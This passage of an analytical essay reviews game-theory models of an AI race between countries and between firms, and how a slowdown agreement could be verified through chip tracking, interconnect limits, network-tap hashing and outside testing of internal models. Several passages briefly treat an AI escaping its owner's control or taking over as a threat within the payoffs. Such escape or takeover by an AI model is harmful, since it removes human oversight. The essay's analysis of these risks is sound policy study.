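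The same model clears up a common confusion about losing. The post quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who says AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it. To people who fear AI, Ash says, building a superintelligence is the same as firing it. He argues that a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival secretly succeeded, so deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

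Ash is right that a country betrayed in this way would have no second chance. That gives it reason to want strong assurance before holding back, but no reason to race against a rival that really has stopped. In the post's model, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It does in the worked example, but only because a low v also makes the shared order less attractive.

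A slowdown might also reduce the risk too little. If joint restraint cut the risk from 50% to only 40%, v would have to be at least 0.67 for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. People who doubt that extra time would help researchers make AI safe therefore have a reason to see a prisoner's dilemma, even if they fully accept that AI is dangerous.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) gives the clearest formal version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the danger.

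Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that exceeds c, the harm to each country from the shared danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a coordination game, in which neither country has a reason to accelerate if both are cautious. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if c is less than 1.6.

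So despite their title, Abraham and colleagues conclude only that the race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the prize for coming first were big, the advantage from hurrying large and the danger modest. Their model also assumes that the danger is just as great when one country accelerates as when both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating can then join in without adding to the danger, so racing is always the best reply to racing. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding accumulating existential risk to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

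*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, is more pessimistic. It lists five conditions for a coordination failure, including that each actor does better by defecting, and argues that AI development meets all of them. It cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence, because both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. The war shows that enemies will race to build a weapon that endangers each other. But a drone seldom threatens the side that launches it, so the war is weak evidence about a technology that could kill its own makers.

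Dasdan makes a better point about the number of actors. When there are many, each one's restraint achieves less, but the temptation to defect remains. Suppose you will hold back only if you are at least 67% sure that nobody else will race. A single rival that is 90% likely to hold back meets that threshold. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that they all hold back is only 66%, just short of the threshold.

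This matters more for companies than for countries, because more companies are at the frontier. But an American company may mind losing to another American company less than the United States would mind losing to China. If v is 0.8 between the companies, each needs to be only 22% sure that all the others will hold back. A company with four rivals would then need to think each one about 68% likely to hold back, which is almost the same confidence that a country with one rival needs when v is 0.3. The companies' lower stakes roughly offset their greater number. A founder who cares mainly about personally winning has a lower v and needs more assurance.

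### Why racing alone might not pay

Several papers argue that states would gain less from racing than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. The boldest is by Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, who accept two premises of the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their survival first. They argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

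- **War.** If an American project were about to cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack it first. The United States could avoid this risk only if its adversaries did not grasp what was coming, if it kept the project secret, or if they expected to win themselves. The first would remove the reason to race, the second is unlikely for a project of that size, and the third implies a dangerously close race.
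- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also probably requires capabilities to improve very fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control them.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same decisive advantage over their own fellow citizens. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

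The danger of war could determine which game the countries are in. In the worked example, if racing alone carried an additional one-in-ten chance of provoking a ruinous war, worth 0 to the country that raced, its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.45. It would then do better to stop than to race against a rival that had stopped, for any v above zero. The danger of concentrated power has a similar effect. If victory might bring a dictatorship at home, an order that your country leads is worth less to you, and a shared order looks better by comparison.

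Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's number comes first.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is better when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means when p is above about 11%. They infer that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

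Another of their examples leads to the opposite conclusion. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because building gives it a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and stopping gives it only 80%. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it, and it is only 80% sure.

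The two examples require very different amounts of trust because they assume different levels of danger. In the first, racing alone is only a fifth as good as joint restraint, as if a lone racer had at least an 80% chance of ruin. In the second, racing alone is nearly as good as joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of losing control, so they show that racing may be self-defeating under its own premises, but not that a little trust would prevent a race.

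*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) changes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in two steps. At first, a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone.

First they reduce the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. Besides takeover by misaligned AI, they describe four ways hurried development could end in catastrophe: misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual, irreversible handover of power to AI systems. Getting AI to do what its developers intend would address the takeover risk but not necessarily the others. The reduction doesn't change anyone's best reply, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

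Then they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Domination might require a very large lead, and rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before it gained one. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint, and they say racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is true only in the strict sense. You get 3 either way if your rival holds back, but if it races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so you should race unless you are certain that your rival will hold back. Their argument needs something else to break the tie, and they expect cooperation to bring additional benefits, such as shared work on safety. If those benefits raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4, you should hold back whenever your rival would probably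 do the same. They also say that only the order of their payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, and that extinction may be so much worse than domination that the true payoffs favour restraint more strongly.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* specifies more precisely how much worse a catastrophe must be. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause and make their AI safe. A state that races has a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

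Consider two equally capable states that are fairly confident superintelligence is possible. In one version of the model, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. By the paper's formulas, the outcome then depends on C:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race ("Preemption") |
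| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to ("Trust") |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect ("Safe Harmony") |

If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. States that share in the benefits of each other's success have less reason to race. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds, because hurrying is then less likely to decide who wins.

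The best choices change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states moved at the same speed. For values of C between about 1 and 3.7, the leader should pause even if the other state races, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and little reason to risk a catastrophe. The state that is behind should race, since doing so raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. The paper's term for this is "Subversion". It is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and the possibility of it weakens the hope that an American pause would encourage a Chinese one.

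The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favors restraint. If some risk remained, a catastrophe would have to be worse for pausing to make sense. The paper also argues that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. That evidence shows growing concern about catastrophe, but a government could still be more concerned about its rival.

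### A rival that doesn't believe in the danger

So far both sides have agreed about the risks. Now suppose your rival thinks AI is perfectly safe. At v = 0.3, it expects 1 from racing alone, 0.65 from a joint race or joint restraint, and 0.3 from holding back while you race, so it will race whatever you do. If it also thinks faster progress brings cures and growth sooner, it prefers a joint race to joint restraint.

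Carlsmith notes that such a rival fits neither game. It has nothing to gain from an agreement except your slowing down. It might even sign one intending to break it, so you could infer little from its signature about what it would do.

A country can set off a race without dismissing the risk entirely. By the figures above, at v = 0.3, a country that puts the risk of racing alone at 25% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 50% is in a stag hunt. If these two countries face each other, the less worried one races. The more worried one then expects about 0.29 from racing and 0.12 from holding back, so it races too. It does so even though it dreads a race, and understanding each other better wouldn't change either country's choice.

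The formal models mostly don't address this problem. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves differing beliefs to future work. Yet it may be most realistic to assume that rivals disagree about the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They see one advantage in this, since a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously is less likely to start a war to prevent it. But such a government may also underestimate the chance of losing control.

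If a rival doubts the danger, it isn't racing out of fear of the other country, so a promise to hold back won't stop it, though convincing it that the danger is real might. A country that finds strong evidence of danger therefore has a selfish reason to share it, even with an adversary. The adversary would need to be able to reproduce the evidence, because it may suspect a trick to slow it down, as Chinese state media did when Amodei proposed pacing. If the adversary remains unconvinced, the worried country would have to make racing less attractive to it, through sanctions or other pressure.

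### How expecting a race can start one

If both sides do believe in the danger, their expectations of each other can decide the outcome. When v = 0.3, as before, each country needs to be 67% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If both begin 75% sure, both hold back, and if both begin 60% sure, both race. Either way, each sees that its choice was right, given what the other did. The countries have the same values and face the same risks in both cases, but they expect 0.585 each when both hold back and about half that when both race.

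Carlsmith warns of this self-fulfilling prophecy. A government can also use it to encourage restraint by credibly showing that it is willing to do its part.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their case mainly on the danger of provoking a rival. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. Racing may convince the rival that it must also race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible even when it isn't. In July 2025 they argued that there was not yet a true race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and anyone could download the weights of many leading models. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned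 the United States against provoking it to start.

Sceptics can point to what Chinese companies say. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. The plan is not government strategy, though Beijing could adopt it. An American government looking for signs of a race would find them in such plans, and China could find them in President Trump's remarks about winning.

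A rival that is in a prisoner's dilemma or dismisses the danger would race even against a trusting opponent, so expecting cooperation does not create it in the same way. At v = 0.3, a country that mistakenly trusts such a rival gets 0.12 instead of the 0.29 it could have had by racing. It therefore makes sense to look for signs of restraint that are hard to fake, and to offer such signs in return. Rivals who can watch and respond to each other over time have more chances to do this than players who each choose once.

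## When two rivals slow down without an agreement

Rivals that watch each other can sometimes slow down together without promising anything. For companies, this would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each would be deciding for itself. It also wouldn't need a government to enforce it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this could happen between two firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but states care about much besides profit, so the examples below are about companies.

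### How the model works

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g < 1, whatever the firms do. The firms face no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, they face a hazard λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. λ is constant in the simplest version of the model, but in the general version it can rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

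Only the leader's capability affects the danger, so a follower that slows down makes nobody safer. After a pause above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. The firms discount future profits at rate r. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and ½ if both move at the speed of safety, g.

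Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on who is ahead:

- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead picks the best moment to start waiting for its rival, which may be at once, after racing a little further, or never.

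A pair of strategies counts as an equilibrium here only if neither firm could gain by departing from its own strategy in any position, including positions the two would never reach.

### Three levels of hazard

A profit stream that starts at 1, grows at rate x, is discounted at rate r and faces a hazard λ is worth 1/(r + λ − x). With r = 3, consider two firms that are level on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate 0.5 with no hazard, and each firm expects 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at rate 1 but face the hazard, and each firm expects 1/(3 + λ − 1), which is less than 0.4 when λ is above 0.5.

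The general cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the growth a firm gives up. Slowing from full speed to g lowers a firm's growth by (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, or 0.5. Joint restraint therefore benefits the firms when the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows alone regains nothing, so it benefits only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

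| Constant hazard | In the example | Equilibria among the two strategies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms earn more from a race than from pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer pacing, but racing is the best reply to a committed racer |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing even if its rival keeps racing |

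The middle region is a stag hunt. In the bottom region, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, so it isn't a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between them would be useless there, although everyone else might badly want them to slow down.

The cutoffs can be very high for firms whose profits are growing fast. If a race would double each firm's profit every year and safety advances at half of full speed, the lower cutoff is a hazard of about 0.35 a year, or a 29% chance of disaster within a year. If a race would raise profits by only 10% a year, the cutoff is about a 5% chance. Few people who worry about AI think the annual risk is anywhere near 29%, so concern for profit alone may not slow a booming industry. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm a disaster did to others.

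### Why a leader may not want to go first

In the middle region, a leader that slows down can do well or badly depending on what its rival does after catching up. The paper gives an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, meaning that a race starting at the threshold is worth as much as one with a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold, which is a capability of 0.2, and the follower is at 0.1.

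Against a follower committed to racing, a leader that races immediately gets 1/2.9, or 0.3448, for each unit of its initial profit. Suppose the leader instead advances at the speed of safety until the follower draws level, and then resumes racing. The gap of 0.1 closes at a speed of ½, so this takes 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays constant during that time, because its own progress adds as much as the follower's takes away. The safe interval is worth about 0.150, and the race that follows is worth about 0.189 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than 0.3448, so the leader should race immediately.

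Against a rival that follows the pacing strategy, the same slowdown leads to lasting restraint and is worth about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it expects the rival to pace once it catches up, and race if it doesn't.

At a hazard of 1.2, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Racing immediately is worth 0.3125 to the leader, while slowing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth about 0.322, because the leader avoids the danger for a while. That is why racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy above the upper cutoff. Only a firm that is ahead gains this way. If the two are level and one slows down, the other carries the frontier forward and the danger remains.

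A large lead can also make restraint less attractive. By the paper's formulas, with a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold will wait for a pacing rival only if its lead is less than about 0.29. With a larger lead, the wait is so long that the leader would rather race forever. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold will wait however large its lead is. A bigger lead makes slowing down easier for a leader that wants to use the time for safety, as people who favour burning a lead usually assume, but a leader that cares only about profit also has more to lose by slowing down.

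Firms can also wait too long to slow down. With the same constant hazard, two level firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. A pause from that point lasts about 0.12 units of time, during which they forgo growth and are still in danger. If they are further above the threshold, each expects to gain more by racing to the end. This is a reason not to save a slowdown for the last moment, at least for firms that are already in danger by then.

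### Threats, patience and faster safety progress

Firms could also pace because each threatens to race if the other does. Under a grim trigger, both advance at the speed of safety until either departs from it, and then both race forever. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this strategy can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every stage. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing. The result holds for many profit functions, but with the one used here it gives the same lower cutoff as before, so threats don't extend pacing to hazards at which the firms would rather race.

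A grim trigger is also unforgiving. The firms in the model see each other's capabilities perfectly, so they never start a race by mistake. A real company might misread a rival's new AI system as a departure from pacing, and that error would set off permanent racing.

If the two firms are patient enough, they can sometimes both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by both pacing. Each waits because it expects a turn of its own, and each would race if the other broke the pattern. But taking turns moves the frontier above the safety threshold, so two firms that cooperate in their own interest may still accept danger that the public would not.

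Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from ½ to ¾, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Faster safety progress weakens the reason to pace by making a race less dangerous, because the frontier gets ahead of safety more slowly. But it also reduces how much growth the firms give up by pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this second effect is at least as strong as the first. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above safety, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

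Patience affects the cutoffs only if the hazard rises during a race. Patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part, which makes racing less attractive to them. With a constant hazard, the discount rate still affects what threats can achieve. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level on the threshold will race in every equilibrium, including those with elaborate promises and punishments.

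### When rivals find out late

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, a company can develop an AI model for months before outsiders learn what the model can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed detection lag L between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is hidden, earns nothing and creates no danger.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up because the first firm is already moving at full speed. The first firm keeps its lead and the higher profits that come with it until a disaster occurs.

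With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and about 0.417 if it never does. Honest pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating becomes more profitable than pacing once the lag is longer than about 0.61. The same calculation at other hazards gives these limits:

| Constant hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
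|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 | No lag is short enough |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Any lag |

If the unit of time is a year, the middle three limits are about one, three and seven months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the acceptable lag depends on the danger. When the lag exceeds the limit, racing is a firm's best reply whether its rival paces or races. Since both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, secrecy has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Companies can therefore gain by letting outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, reveal their internal progress sooner.

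Above the upper cutoff, the lag doesn't matter. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm that could race in secret forever would expect about 0.370, less than the 0.4 it gets by pacing, so it has no reason to cheat. The firms may still race, though, because if they start level and both expect a race, neither can make itself safer by slowing alone.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is optimistic, because a company could lose control of a system it uses only internally. The danger would then begin before its rival had a chance to respond.

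### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Faster detection can also make restraint harder in an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms choose only when to stop and cannot restart. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay. If both firms are known to be rational, however, shorter delays can help them stop. With long delays, a race can continue until disaster because neither firm expects its stop to bring a prompt response. With short enough delays, both eventually stop, although each would prefer the other to stop first. They stop later than they would with perfect monitoring, by an amount comparable to the average delay.

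The result changes when each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Rational firms could stop together on a set date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. If firms can quickly learn whether a rival has stopped, stopping first is less risky. But a joint stop also becomes harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to continue briefly and stop only after confirming that its rival has.

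In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. A joint stop can work if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is shorter than about 0.6, a firm can risk stopping first, and a permanent race between two rational firms is no longer inevitable. Because better monitoring shortens the delay, modest improvements could do harm when trust is very low, and larger ones could undo that harm. The example also shows how little trust may be enough when a race is very dangerous, since the hazard here is twice the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.

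### Rushing into a bad gamble

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to be the first to deploy AGI, which costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. They expect:

- **First to deploy:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
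- **Second:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is one half and a disaster costs each player 200. Being first is better than being second once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 220. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the prize is 100, the first player expects −60 and the second −100, so both hurry to be first despite the expected loss. If the cost of a disaster doubles, the region runs from 20 to 420.

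Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will, so one player's restraint can't influence the other's choice. This leaves out the case in which neither deploys, where both get 0 in the example. Suppose that a player who waits expects the rival to hold back too with probability q. Waiting is then worth −100(1 − q), which is better than −60 if q is above 40%. If the loss from a disaster is 400 instead of 200, q only has to be above 20%. Once restraint has a chance of preventing deployment, a worse disaster makes restraint easier to justify, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

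Tan's comparison with nuclear war supports this. A state that doesn't strike first in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive, and in Tan's formula the threshold for striking rises with the destruction a war would cause.

Both models include a disaster that ruins everyone, but they differ in whether one firm's slowdown can affect the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it can, either because the firm's rival responds or because the firm is ahead and its slowdown holds back the frontier. In Tan's model, waiting leaves the danger unchanged.

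Tan's assumption is most plausible at the end of a race. If one irreversible deployment will decide the outcome and a rival is days away from it, the two sides may have no time to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits gradual progress over months or years. Tan suggests that monitoring could calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but could also set off a final sprint if the side that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

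The models also predict different reactions to a warning. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs, because a higher estimate of D cancels out just as the old one did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that learn the hazard is higher than they thought have more reason to pace. The companies' response to the Hugging Face break-in fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction somewhat better, but their pauses were short and they kept releasing models, so this is weak evidence that they would restrain each other for long.

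Tan's model does show a danger in the argument for racing responsibly. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. Being first is then worth an extra 200 × 0.1 = 20, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would want to be first even if the prize were worthless. The premium grows with D, so the players who most fear a disaster may hurry the most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is the same whoever leads, so this motive doesn't arise.

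Because Tan's players can't influence each other by waiting, the remedies have to change the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To make the players as cautious as their joint interest requires, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin (2D, or 400 in the example), which Tan accepts nobody could post. A smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example, promising the second player about 48% of it would be enough.

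A model in which firms also choose their safety effort falls between these two. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in the model may race even when AGI has a negative expected value, but a firm that credibly commits to going slower can slow the others.

### Where the pacing result might fail

Fudenberg and Koh's September model has only two firms, while several AI firms are near the frontier. A leader that slows down alone can hold back the frontier only until the next firm catches up, so the leader gains little when competitors are close behind. Each additional firm might also miss a rival's slowdown or doubt the danger.

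*Racing to Ruin* extends its argument for stopping under perfect monitoring to any number of firms, so adding firms does not necessarily make restraint impossible. At a certain level of danger, the last firm still racing would prefer to stop. The firm before it can foresee this and stops too, and so on back to the first. This reasoning holds only if every firm sees every stop immediately and trusts the others to reason the same way.

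The model also assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. If firms that slowed down moved researchers to safety work, the threshold would rise faster and pacing would be more attractive than the model implies. But if safety research depends on access to ever stronger AI models, slowing down could make the threshold rise more slowly.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of their earlier model in which safety never catches up, so a pause leaves the existing danger in place permanently. A firm deciding whether to continue then cares only about the hazard that further progress would add. A severe hazard that is no longer rising can't stop the race, because the firms bear it whether or not they continue. A higher background hazard can prolong the race, since firms that expect to be ruined soon have less to lose. Pacing therefore depends on people believing that safety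 research will eventually make today's systems safe.

Finally, the firms in the model know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, but real developers don't. Some danger might also remain even if they tried to pace. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 in a race and 0.5 under pacing. Pacing is then worth about 0.333, less than the 0.345 from racing. The firms compare the 0.4 reduction in hazard from pacing with the 0.5 in growth they would give up. A very dangerous race can therefore continue because the firms doubt that slowing down would make them much safer.

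Disagreement about the hazard causes the same problem for firms as for countries. A firm that estimates the hazard to be below the lower cutoff will race. A more worried rival that is equally advanced can then no longer reduce the danger by holding back, so it races too.

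## Whether an agreement could be checked and enforced

A rival that doubts the danger might sign an agreement to slow down and then race in secret. The others can safely comply only if they would detect this in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that the detection lag they can tolerate depends on how dangerous a race would be.

A country or company could cheat by hiding chips, training a forbidden model on known chips, using a finished model for a forbidden purpose, or discovering methods that need fewer chips. A government can investigate its own companies for all of these, backed by search warrants and fines, so checking is hardest between countries.

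In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assess which agreements states could check. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that armies use AI for work they must keep secret.

| What states agree to do | Could they check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
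|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

A slowdown depends mostly on regulating data centres. States can't yet check each other's compliance with such rules, but Harack and colleagues think states could do so within a few years if they wanted to.

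### Chips and data centres

AI chips are easier to monitor than research or software. Only a few companies can make them, and most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the US and China, relies on this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would send auditors to chip factories, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

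A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate of how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. If China owned a tenth of the world's total, the upper figure would be about a seventh of China's own computing power.

The AI Futures Project still thinks a hidden programme would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage and gives it a less than 10% chance of success in the scenario, so it concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A commenter on its blog objects that China might cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the hidden programme failed. But the deal would also slow China's main programme, and a small secret one would be a poor substitute. The objection is strongest if China cares more about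 holding America back than about advancing itself.

Inspectors would have other ways to find hidden chips. Satellites and spies can reveal large construction projects and unusual investment in power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records of specialised data-centre parts, whistleblower programmes, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms, a method the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses at nuclear sites. A new data centre might attract attention before it opened, but chips diverted before the deal might stay hidden for years.

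Inspectors would like to exempt small clusters, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may let a cheat combine many of them for one large run. If thousands of consumer devices could also carry out such a run, monitoring AI chips would no longer be enough. Whistleblowers might still reveal the project, since people would have to organise it.

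### Training runs

Inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for, as well as where they are. Switching off all the chips would be easy to check but very costly, so most proposals would block large training runs but allow inference, which means running finished models.

One way to separate training from inference is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training usually requires them to share very large updates, while inference mostly sends text in and out. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits did separate training from inference. A cheat could compress the updates or share them less often, but it is uncertain how well that would work for the largest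 models.

Another method records what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every wire to the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short string that identifies the data without revealing it. An auditor can later choose some records and require the owner to produce the original data inside a secure facility. If the owner has altered the data, the hashes won't match. The facility can also repeat the computation to check that the owner described it accurately.

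An auditor who picks records at random can catch a large forbidden training run by checking only a few of them. If the auditor checks one record in 10,000, a large run that produces 50,000 false records has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but a small experiment that produces 1,000 has a 90% chance. An auditor who took samples every week could discover a large run within weeks.

The monitoring equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, though monitoring traffic inside it would be harder. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the total cost of the initial hardware at a few billion dollars.

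Time is the bigger obstacle. The AI Futures Project thinks the technology for checking an agreement would take one or two years to prepare. Harack and colleagues say engineers might design and deploy equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but new features inside the chips would take years to spread. A rival would also struggle to confirm that those features did nothing else, because nobody can examine an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it.

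### Models inside a company

Limits on training would not catch a company that used a finished model to do AI research, because that is inference. On the network, this research looks much like any other use of the model. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict it, so an inspector enforcing the waiting period would need to know what the company was asking its models to do.

Outsiders have begun to get access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for releases, which would shorten the time a company could have a dangerous model without outsiders knowing. But METR can test only the models that companies choose to share.

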